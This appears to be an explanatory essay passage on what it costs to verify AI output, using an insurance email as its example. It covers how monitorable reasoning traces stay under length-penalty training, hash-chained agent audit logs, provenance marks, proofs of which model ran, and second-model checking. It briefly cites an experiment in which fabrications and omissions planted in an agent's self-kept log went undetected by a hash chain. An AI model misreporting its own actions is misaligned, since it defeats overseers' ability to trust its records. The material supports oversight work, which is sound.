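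A developer also has to find out how monitorable its model is. The experiments in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* took roughly 3,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips and 2,000 on its newer B200s. If those rent for $1.50 and $4 an hour, the experiments would cost $12,500. That is just over a cent per answer for a company that serves a million answers and about a thousandth of a cent for one that serves a billion.

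### Penalties for length

Developers have good reason to make traces shorter, since every token costs computing and keeps the user waiting. One method is a length penalty in reinforcement learning, where a model generates several responses to a question and receives a reward for each. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, applied one to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The reward for a response was

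*r* = *c* − *g* × clip[(*ℓ* − *ℓ*med) / (*ℓ*max − *ℓ*med)].

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *ℓ* is the response's length, and *ℓ*med and *ℓ*max are the median and maximum lengths among the eight responses to the same question. The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. The switch *g* is 1 if all eight responses are correct and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to questions the model already answers reliably.

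If the median length is 600 tokens and the longest response has 1,000, a correct response gets the full reward at up to 600 tokens, 0.5 at 800, and 0 at 1,000, the same as a wrong response. A step that only helps a reader follow the argument makes the response longer without increasing its reward.

Anwar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna rate each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer) and for legibility (whether a person can follow it). The overall score is the square root of their product. After 200 steps of training, the average score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, had fallen about 8%, from 3.794 to 3.480. In a related test on GPQA questions, the median trace shrank by about two thirds, from 681 tokens to 230.

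It is hard to say how many more mistakes a checker would miss because of that 8%. In one example, about a hydrogen atom that loses energy in two steps, the compressed trace mentions that several intermediate states are allowed but continues with only one. The insurance equivalent would be a trace that names three exclusions but analyzes only the first.

Accuracy also fell, from 50.4% to 44.3% on GPQA-Diamond and from 77.9% to 58.8% on AIME, a set of competition math problems not used in training. Anwar and colleagues call the effect slight, but I wouldn't call a 19-point drop slight. The lower accuracy gives sellers a reason not to compress reasoning too far, because buyers are more likely to notice wrong answers than missing steps.

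The researchers then trained the compressed model again, this time rewarding traces that carried information about the answer. For response *i*, with question *x*, trace *z* and final output *o*, the reward was

*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) × [log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log (average over *k* of *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))].

The first term measures how probable the output is after its own trace, and the second measures the output's average probability across all the traces sampled for that question. If every trace makes the output equally likely, the reward is zero, because a monitor learns nothing about the output from reading this particular trace. Dividing by |*o*ᵢ|, the output's length, keeps long outputs from counting more. The training concentrated on the less informative traces and limited how much the model's answers after a given trace could change.

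The training recovered 56.3% of the lost score on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80.2% of the token savings. An improvement also appeared when two other models, from Anthropic and Google, did the judging. On AIME, the training recovered only 23.6% of the lost score.

Compressing less would have achieved much of that recovery without the new method. Halfway through compression, after 100 steps, the score was 3.617 and the median trace had 315 tokens. Stopping there would have avoided 44% of the loss and kept about 81% of the reduction in length. The additional training recovered about 13 percentage points more of the loss than stopping early would have, at roughly the same length. Anwar and colleagues also report that a plain reward for longer traces was competitive in this experiment.

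Some of the trade-off is unavoidable, because each step in a trace takes tokens. But the last tokens that compression removed were unusually useful to a reader, and adding back a fifth of the tokens saved recovered more than half of the lost score. If the clerk's 4,000-token trace shrank and grew in the same proportions, the prices would be as follows.

| How the model drafts the email | Reasoning tokens | Total price in 2026 | Multiple of base price |
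|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0 | $0.0026 | 1.0 |
| Compressed reasoning | 1,350 | $0.0077 | 2.9 |
| Compressed, then retrained to be informative | 1,875 | $0.0097 | 3.7 |
| Full reasoning | 4,000 | $0.0176 | 6.7 |
| Full reasoning and a 500-token translation | 4,000 | $0.0236 | 9.0 |

Restoring half of the lost readability costs a fifth of a cent per email, or about $200,000 a month for a seller with a hundred million monthly emails. The expense would be worthwhile if it saved clerks just a quarter of a second per email.

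Length penalties don't always make traces less informative. Small open models trained on math with a length penalty on correct answers became more likely to acknowledge that a hint in the prompt had determined their answer. They took more shortcuts on some tasks, but other tests showed no critically bad side effects. This is consistent with the result for GPT-OSS-120B, because a trace can mention the consideration that decided the answer and still leave out half of the steps.

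### Readability as a by-product of training

Ordinary training can make a model easier to monitor even when the developer isn't trying to. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small open models with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting, and tracked their monitorability using g-mean² scores. Most of the improvement came early. With a mixture of math, code, science and instruction-following tasks, the score rose by up to 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by a further 0.09 in the next 500. With math alone, it rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04. The early gains are somewhat inflated because they use the best score reached at any point in those 300 steps. OpenAI similarly saw monitorability rise at first and then change little in two much larger training runs.

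The choice of training data made a large difference, and instruction-following tasks, which ask a model to satisfy stated constraints, helped the most. Xiong and colleagues gave two models trained on the other subjects 600 more steps of these tasks, and peak scores rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for one and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the other. Some of that gain may come from the longer training, but the late gains from other data were mostly small. The developer pays for the extra steps once, whereas longer traces cost money on every answer.

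Xiong and colleagues found no consistent link between monitorability and capability, so a buyer can't assume that the model with the best benchmark scores also has the most informative traces. Trace length isn't a reliable guide either. More reasoning during use made OpenAI's models easier to monitor, but in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, allowing longer responses during training raised performance and seemed to limit the gains in monitorability. A buyer who pays for longer traces may therefore get better answers without better evidence for them.

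## Logs, origin marks and proof of which model ran

A reasoning trace's reliability depends on what the model writes in it, but other evidence comes from the software and hardware around the model. A log, or audit trail, records which documents the insurance assistant opened and what it sent. An origin mark identifies the system that made a file, and a proof of execution establishes which model wrote an answer. None of these shows that an answer is true. The clerk's email could have a complete log, a valid origin mark and a mathematical proof that the approved model wrote it, and still give the customer the wrong deductible.

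### The record of one email

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a log design for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as databases and email. The log has an eight-field entry for each action. If the insurance assistant sent the email itself, the entry might contain the following.

| Field | Entry for the clerk's email |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposed sending this text to this customer |
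| Rule checks | A rule on payment promises required a person's approval |
| Human approval | The clerk's name, what she saw on the screen and when she approved it |
| Execution | The exact command that went to the mail server |
| Effects | The mail server accepted the message |
| Sources | The policy summary and the claims file, with a code identifying the version of each |
| Software | The versions of the assistant and its tools |
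| Delegation | Which other agent, if any, asked for the email, and with what authority |

The sources field would show whether the assistant opened the endorsement that changed the deductible, but the log could not show whether the model took it into account. Bindschaedler and colleagues left out reasoning traces because their form varies between models, they may contain private information, and a model provider's contract may forbid logging them. An insurer that wants the reasons as well as the actions has to store the traces separately, if it can get them.

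### Making the log hard to alter

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. Any change to the data gives a different code. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so entry 42 contains the hash of entry 41.

Suppose entry 41 shows that the assistant opened only the policy summary. If someone at the insurer later adds the endorsement to that entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 42. Correcting entry 42 changes its hash too, so the person has to rewrite every later entry. Linking entries by hash is much older than AI agents, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

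An insurer that controls the whole log can still rewrite all of it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that anyone relying on a log kept in the operator's own systems still has to trust the operator. To remove that dependence, the insurer can regularly send the latest hash to an auditor or a time-stamping service, or publish it on a blockchain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different places. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the final entry because there was no later entry to check it against. Computing a hash for each batch of 100 entries exposed that edit too. Publishing the batch hashes also exposed forks, in which an operator shows different versions of the log to different people.

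This protection requires very little time or storage. The full system took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. In a test of another system, *AuditWeave* (2026), hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding items to a list in memory, but one processor core could record about 44,600 entries a second. A company that drafts 10 million emails a month, with ten entries for each, needs to record an average of about 39 entries a second.

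A hash chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The insurer's policy archive should therefore keep its own record of which documents the assistant requested, and someone should compare that record with the assistant's log.

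### What the log costs

Suppose the company with 10 million emails a month stores 20 kilobytes for each and keeps them for six months. That is enough for the question and answer (about 7 kilobytes), ten log entries (5) and some of the retrieved policy text (8). After six months the company holds

10,000,000 × 20 KB × 6 = 1,200,000,000 KB, or 1.2 terabytes.

Plain cloud storage would cost $24 a month at two cents per gigabyte a month. Saving a 4,000-token reasoning trace with each email would nearly double that cost, which would still be trivial.

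Staff and search cost far more. The table below uses OpenAI's price for searchable file storage and the blockchain fees projected by Bindschaedler and colleagues. The storage rate and staffing figures are my assumptions, and actual staffing will vary widely.

| Item | Basis | Cost per month | Cost per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain storage | 1.2 terabytes at 2 cents per gigabyte | $24 | $0.0000024 |
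| Publishing hashes | One for every 1,000 entries, on a low-fee blockchain | $230 | $0.000023 |
| Searchable storage | 1.2 terabytes at 10 cents per gigabyte a day | $3,600 | $0.00036 |
| Staff review | One email in 1,000, two minutes each at $30 an hour | $10,000 | $0.0010 |
| Capture across tools | One engineer who keeps the connections working | $15,000 | $0.0015 |
| Legal disclosure | 20 disputes, five hours each at $200 an hour | $20,000 | $0.0020 |

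The total is about $49,000 a month, or half a cent per email, which is nearly twice the price of generating the email. Plain storage makes up 0.05% of the total. At 100,000 emails a month, the engineer alone would cost 15 cents per email.

Capturing logs takes an engineer's time because the record of a single email comes from several systems. Different companies may run the model, the policy archive, the claims file and the mail server, and each system may identify the same customer differently. When one company changes its software, the log can lose a field without anyone noticing.

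A structured log saves review time. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and searched for the rule check that applied to it. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search of the structured log returned only the relevant entry. At 30 seconds a match, reviewing the first set of results would take about 40 minutes and cost $20, while reviewing the second would cost 25 cents. The comparison somewhat overstates the structured log's advantage, since the researchers wrote the questions themselves and compared it with a very basic alternative.

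Claims emails contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, so the company also has to control who can read the log and remove personal data it no longer has grounds to keep. Deleting an entry would break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this by encrypting the text and putting only a hash of it in the chain. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted text but keeps the entry, so an auditor can still confirm that the system made a decision and what the outcome was.

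Encryption also helps in a lawsuit. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each log entry its own key, so the company can show a court three entries out of a thousand without opening the rest. But software derives those keys from one key for the batch, so if a court ordered the company to hand over the batch key, the recipient could read every entry in the batch. For the same reason, erasing a single customer's data means replacing or destroying the batch key. Whether that satisfies the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, depends partly on what the remaining entries reveal.

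### Keeping records and promising to keep nothing

Some customers want zero data retention, which means the AI provider doesn't routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. This protects confidential text, but the provider can't later use its own records to show what it received or which model it ran. The customer also can't easily confirm that the provider kept nothing.

Over several months in 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services to test how providers handled them, according to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account, so if anyone tried a key, Dragos could tell which prompt it came from. Dragos concluded that attackers had breached at least three providers. The Chinese edition,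 *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), adds that none of the three knew until Dragos told them, and that some of the stolen prompts carried a zero-retention flag. Even with that flag, a provider has to hold a prompt while processing it, and an intruder can copy it then.

Dragos also found a conflict between logging and privacy that involved no intruder. One Chinese lab's systems had extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its model, and from about two thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, then explained that its security monitoring had copied addresses from some requests into a log and automatically visited some of them. It turned the feature off on the affected routes and deleted the addresses.

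MiniMax found no sign that outsiders had seen prompts or responses, apart from the visits to the addresses. But The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters and Dragos's research chief, says unidentified parties accessed confidential data, including data from users who had opted out of retention.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes an example of enforcement. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, dropped three of them and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 model endpoints, some only as a precaution. It plans to run tests like Dragos's continuously. Such tests can expose a broken promise, but a provider that passes may still be keeping prompts without anyone misusing them.

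A provider can reconcile the two aims by signing a hash of the prompt, the response and the model version, sending it to a customer such as an insurer, and deleting its own copy of the text. The customer keeps the text and can use the signed hash to show what the provider received and returned. But this moves the storage cost and the privacy risk to the customer, and it gives the provider's security staff less data for detecting attacks.

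### Signed records and watermarks

An origin mark travels with the file, unlike a log, which stays with the company that keeps it. The main standard for signed marks comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI, camera makers and news organizations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's manifest, a list of statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The issuer signs the manifest and binds it to the file cryptographically, so software can detect later changes.

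Suppose the customer sends the insurer a photograph of a damaged roof. A manifest could show that a particular model of camera took it and that nobody has changed the protected parts since. It could not show that the storm caused the damage or that the roof belongs to the insured building. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), C2PA also lets an issuer exclude some parts of a file from protection, and changes to those parts go undetected.

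Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove manifests. Honest users' files lose them too, so a missing manifest reveals little. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that deterring deliberate removal would require treating every unmarked file as suspect, which works only if photographs and human writing also carry marks.

A statistical watermark is part of the content itself. In one common method for text, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the system makes tokens from one half slightly more likely. In an unmarked email of 500 tokens, about 250 would fall in the favored half, with a standard deviation of

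√(500 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 11.

If the watermark raises the count to 300, the count is about 4.5 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. Someone with the key can be fairly confident that the marked system wrote the email. A short reply has too few tokens for such confidence, and paraphrasing or translating the email can remove the pattern.

Correcting the deductible from $1,000 to $5,000 changes only a token or two and leaves the watermark intact, so the clerk can't tell from the watermark who supplied the number. A manifest can describe an edit precisely but is easier to lose. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) therefore suggests combining the two, with a surviving watermark pointing to a fuller record stored elsewhere.

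Neither mark should need much computation. The text watermark adds a keyed random split to the billions of calculations a large model already performs for each token. Signing a manifest is a brief cryptographic operation. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype performed a similar task, preparing and signing a blockchain transaction, in up to about 30 milliseconds.

Getting other companies to preserve and display the marks is the harder problem. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, published 516 posts over three weeks in 2025 and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI-generated content. In March 2026, it ran another test with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had all promised to label such material but did so inconsistently, with LinkedIn and Pinterest doing best.

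Some failures come from incompatible formats. IPTC, a standards body for news media, reports that Instagram recognized some images from Meta's AI tool while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had put its mark in a field that the other platforms apparently don't read. OpenAI and Google use C2PA metadata instead.

The Washington Post tested eight platforms' support for C2PA by uploading a marked AI video to each. According to *Platform Transparency Falters*, only YouTube told viewers that AI had made it, and the notice was hard to find. The test checked only for visible labels, so it can't establish how many marks survived the upload, because a platform may keep a mark without showing it. Either way, a company that pays to mark its output depends on platforms that may gain nothing from showing the mark to viewers.

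### Proving which model ran

Model substitution may not be limited to unofficial resellers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models gave outputs that did not fit the published weights, the numbers that define a trained model. A signed log would not expose a substitution if the provider wrote the wrong model name in it.

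The strongest evidence of which model ran is a cryptographic proof. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that anyone can check against the commitment, without having the weights, to confirm that this model produced the answer. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights, which matters to companies that keep them secret.

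Models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding depends on the chip and on what else it is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a test in which 1,000 runs of the same request on one Qwen model produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked its most likely token. A proof needs calculations that give the same result every time, so the provider has to convert the model to whole numbers, which changes some of its answers.

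In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved every token of an answer from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Solberg works at MoonMath.ai and was measuring his own system. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost 6.4 cents. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. If the cost rose in proportion to length, the 1,500 tokens of the clerk's question and email would cost 2.3 cents to prove, about nine times the base price.

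The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The mismatches affect quality less than one might expect, because several words are often equally suitable. On two newer Qwen models, the conversion changed scores on tests of general knowledge and grade-school math by less than two percentage points.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, and a company with 10 million emails a month would reach that number in an hour and a half. The system therefore suits open models, whose weights are already public.

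FlashProve hides the weights and handles a larger model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect model substitution by a routing service and tampering by an attacker. Anthropic built it with researchers at institutions including EPFL and MIT, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times per processor, and 94 times under the heaviest load. Checking one proof took about 17 seconds.

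The checks behind these figures are limited. Solberg notes that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most likely next one after up to 1,024 tokens of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. A reply that the provider cut short also passes, as a shorter reply. If the provider cut the clerk's email short, the proof would not reveal that a sentence about an exclusion was missing.

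FlashProve's proofs also take up about 19 megabytes each, so keeping one for each of 10 million emails a month would take about 940 times as much storage as the log. Proving one email in a hundred, chosen after the provider has sent them all, would cut the computing and storage by 99%. This could still expose a provider that regularly substitutes models, but might miss one that does so rarely.

The technology is less advanced for commercial models with secret weights and hidden instructions. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove these models' outputs without changing how providers run them, but a test on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of processor time.

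*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that saves time by leaving most of the model's calculation unchecked. The provider commits to the whole calculation, then reveals only sampled paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds on Llama-2-7B, compared with 388 seconds for an earlier full proof.

#### Secure hardware

Some processors can run software in a protected area and sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying what they loaded. A customer compares the attestation with the approved version of the software. The customer has to trust the chip makers, and an attacker who steals a signing key or finds a flaw in the protection could defeat this check.

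*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that Nvidia's H100 processors handled 4–8% less work in this mode, with a smaller loss for larger workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that response times rose by 21–30%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss on newer Nvidia chips of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures. Even a 30% increase would add less than a tenth of a cent to the price of the clerk's email.

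Secure hardware could also make logs more complete. If the software that passes on the assistant's requests ran in a protected area, an auditor could confirm that nobody had altered it to skip entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose this but have not built it.

#### Statistical spot checks

A verifier with a trusted copy of the model can also rerun some of the answers. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so Karvonen and colleagues have the provider and the verifier use the same random seed. The verifier feeds the question and the finished answer through its copy in one pass and calculates, for every possible token *i*,

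*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ.

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for the token, *g*ᵢ is noise generated from the seed, and *T* is the temperature, which sets how much the noise matters. The model picks the token with the highest *z*. The verifier subtracts the *z* of the provider's token from the highest *z*. The difference is zero if the two tokens match and small if rounding changed a close choice. Repeated large differences suggest that the provider used another model or other settings.

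When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 output tokens, the test could almost perfectly distinguish the correct model from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight, so one 500-token email might be enough. Small changes in temperature were harder to detect when the provider and the verifier used different chips.

The provider does no extra computing. If the verifier's cost matched Flash's input price, rerunning the clerk's email would cost $0.0011, and checking one email in a hundred would add about a thousandth of a cent per email. But the insurer can rerun the email itself only if the model is open. If the model is closed, the insurer has to rely on the developer or on an auditor with access to the weights.

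| Method | What it establishes | Extra computing or delay | A large model tested | Whom the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | The committed model produced the checked tokens | 41–94 times the computing | 400 billion parameters | The cryptography and the checking software |
| Secure hardware | Approved software ran on a genuine chip | 4–8% less work done, or 21–30% longer responses | 30 billion parameters | The chip makers |
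| Statistical spot check | The output fits the claimed model and settings | None for the provider; one rerun per checked answer | 30 billion parameters | Whoever holds the reference copy |

For most insurance emails, secure hardware or spot checks would make more sense than a full proof, which costs many times more and still leaves the clerk to check the deductible. Spot checks can also find accidental faults. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and made its models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Catching such bugs gives a provider a reason to run the checks even if no customer asks for them.

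## The cost of checking: people, other models and formal proof

If a claims supervisor who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes checking the deductible in the clerk's email, the check costs $5, about 300 times the price of generating the email with one web search.

A check is worth paying for if

chance of an error × share of errors caught × loss from an error > cost of the check.

In the earlier example, five drafts in a thousand understated the deductible by $4,000, and a careful check caught four errors in five. Checking an email therefore avoids an expected loss of 0.005 × 0.8 × $4,000 = $16, which is more than the $5 that the supervisor's check costs. Checking would stop being worthwhile if fewer than about 1.6 drafts in a thousand were wrong, or if a typical error cost less than $1,250.

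A more accurate model can therefore lead to more errors reaching customers. With five errors per thousand drafts, the office checks every draft and misses one error. If the rate falls to 1.5 per thousand, checking costs more than it saves, so the office stops and all 1.5 errors reach customers. The combined cost of checking and errors falls from $9 to $6 per email, but the cost of uncaught errors rises from $4 to $6. Customers are worse off if they bear that cost.

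Evidence changes the right-hand side of the rule. The supervisor's time costs 1.67 cents a second, so a $0.014 search pays for itself if it saves her at least 0.84 seconds of checking. If nobody checks the email, the search saves no checking time, though it may still make the answer more accurate.

The office can also check only the riskiest emails. Suppose one customer in ten has an amended policy, and the drafts for those customers are wrong 4% of the time, while the rest are wrong about 0.1% of the time. Checking an email about an amended policy avoids an expected loss of $128, and checking any other avoids less than $4. If the supervisor checks only the first group, the average cost of checking falls from $5 to 50 cents per email, and she still prevents 80% of the losses that checking every email would prevent. The office can identify these emails from its policy archive without relying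 on the model.

### The verification-value paradox

Lawyers face unusually large losses from errors, partly because courts punish mistakes. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, a 2026 paper on how checking declines, argues that lawyers still check AI-written briefs because skipping the check would cost them more than doing it.

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the need for checking may leave lawyers with little benefit from AI. The net value of an AI tool is the time and money it saves minus the cost of verifying its output. Yuvaraj expects any gain in efficiency to bring a correspondingly greater need for manual checks, because the models have no built-in connection to the facts, nobody can see how they reach an answer, and lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it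 comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis.

Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* illustrates the argument with a hypothetical research task that would take a lawyer ten hours. An AI tool returns an answer with 25 case citations, and the lawyer must confirm that each case exists and supports the point. In the example, this could take eight hours or more, or at least about 19 minutes per citation. At ten minutes per citation, checking would take just over four hours and the tool would save nearly six, but at 24 minutes per citation it would save no time.

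The paradox therefore depends on how long the checks take. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion data, but it has the same weakness. It asserts that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one, and refers to a study of law firms without giving its figures.

Slaw's better objection is that lawyers already verify work by junior colleagues and experts. A lawyer who spends ten hours on research without AI presumably reads the 25 cases in that time. Both methods therefore include the reading, and the AI tool saves the time the lawyer would have spent finding the cases and writing the first draft.

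A commenter on Slaw points out two kinds of checking that AI does add. The first is looking for cases that don't exist, which can take a lawyer a long time and isn't needed with textbooks and citation indexes because they list real ones. A program can do that search instead. The second is checking whether the tool has left out a case that counts against the client. Reading the 25 citations won't reveal the omission, and looking for it could mean repeating much of the research. That seems to me the strongest argument for the paradox.

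Yuvaraj also assumes that lawyers must verify everything, however accurate the tools become. He cites a study in which AI tools built for law firms gave false or inaccurate information 17% to 33% of the time. At $200 an hour, eight hours of checking cost $1,600. If the checks caught every error, they would be worth the money at a 17% error rate whenever a mistake would cost more than about $9,400. At a 1% error rate, a mistake would have to cost more than $160,000. A lawyer who checked only when it was worth the money would therefore check less as the tools improved, but Yuvaraj's standard would still require checking everything.

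The stricter standard makes sense for court filings, where one invented case can harm the client and the lawyer. It is less convincing for an internal summary or a routine contract, and Slaw complains that the paper gives only a paragraph to lawyers who never go to court. The paradox is plausible for litigation research that has to be complete, but Yuvaraj hasn't shown that it holds for most legal work.

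### A second model as the checker

A model can check the clerk's email for far less than the $5 that the supervisor's check costs. If Gemini 3.7 Flash read the question, the draft and a 500-token clause, then wrote a 100-token verdict, the check would cost $0.0019.

Decision models are cheaper still. They return a probability for each permitted answer, such as "supported" or "unsupported", without an explanation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two of them with three fairly cheap language models on 5,003 judgments that people had also made, such as whether a chemistry answer met a marking criterion. One decision model, Jev, cost 6.3 cents to run, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 325 times as much, or about $20. Each decision model was significantly less accurate than the language models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

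At these prices, almost any machine check that catches some errors is worth running. How many it catches depends partly on what the checker can read. *The Specification as Quality Gate*, a 2026 paper on AI code review, argues that a reviewer without an outside specification can only compare code with itself. A model that saw only the clerk's email could detect that two deductibles conflicted, but not that $1,000 was wrong. It would need the policy clause for that, so a good citation helps machine checkers as well as people.

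Models can recognize many of their own mistakes. *Broken by Default*, a 2026 study of AI-written code, took 89 programs that an automated solver had proved vulnerable to attack and asked the model that wrote each one to review it. The models identified 70 of the 89. But every program in the test was vulnerable, so a model that flagged every program it saw would have scored 100%. In ordinary use, false alarms would take up the supervisor's time.

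*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song Tae-Eun, 2026) tested whether a different model makes a better reviewer. The models reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than Opus.

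Song's records have weaknesses. The Opus results are transcriptions without the original output, and Song discarded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.

#### Errors that author and checker share

A second model is most useful when it is right about the things the first got wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often this happens when models judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The number of independent judges that *n* correlated judges are worth is

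*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*] = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4,

where *ρ* is the correlation. Three judges who agree therefore provide much less evidence than they appear to.

The same correlation gives a rough idea of how well one such model would check another. If each is wrong 8% of the time, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60.

The checker would miss about 60% of the first model's errors, compared with 8% if the two models' errors were independent. That difference changes whether the supervisor should also check the clerk's email.

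| How the office checks the email | Checking cost | Errors caught | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | 0% | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Second model, if errors were independent | $0.002 | 92% | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Second model, with shared errors | $0.002 | 40% | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| Supervisor | $5.00 | 80% | $4.00 | $9.00 |
| Second model with shared errors, then supervisor | $5.00 | 88% | $2.40 | $7.40 |

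With shared errors, a supervisor's check saves another $9.60, assuming she catches four in five of the errors the model misses. That rate may be optimistic if those are the hard ones. An office that assumed independent errors would expect her check to save only another $1.28, so it would drop the check.

The true correlation may be lower than 0.56, because a wrong reference answer makes every accurate judge appear to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the reference answers made little difference, but they tested this on weaker models that were wrong 37% of the time. For models that are wrong only 8% of the time, a few faulty references could account for much of the overlap in errors. Choosing between two responses is also a different task from checking a deductible.

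Buying the second check from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as often as models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a broader comparison from 2025, found more shared errors within a company, but also that more accurate models make more similar errors. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of all eleven was still less accurate than a vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok, because the weaker models made more errors of their own.

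Some companies might use a cheap model first and send its uncertain verdicts to a more expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this saves money but adds little accuracy. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models repeated its verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Even with ideal settings, the two-stage checks beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Some verdicts counted as errors may reflect stricter marking rather than mistakes, since most of the models gave lower marks than people did.

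Looking up the deductible in the insurer's database avoids shared errors because the comparison doesn't depend on any model's judgment. A program can check a number this way, but not a complicated argument unless someone first turns the argument into steps that a program can check.

### Formal proof

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can check such arguments. The author writes a statement and a proof in steps basic enough for a computer to verify. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules and rejects any that doesn't follow. The reader doesn't have to trust the person or model that wrote the proof, but still has to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on and any assumptions that the proof declares.

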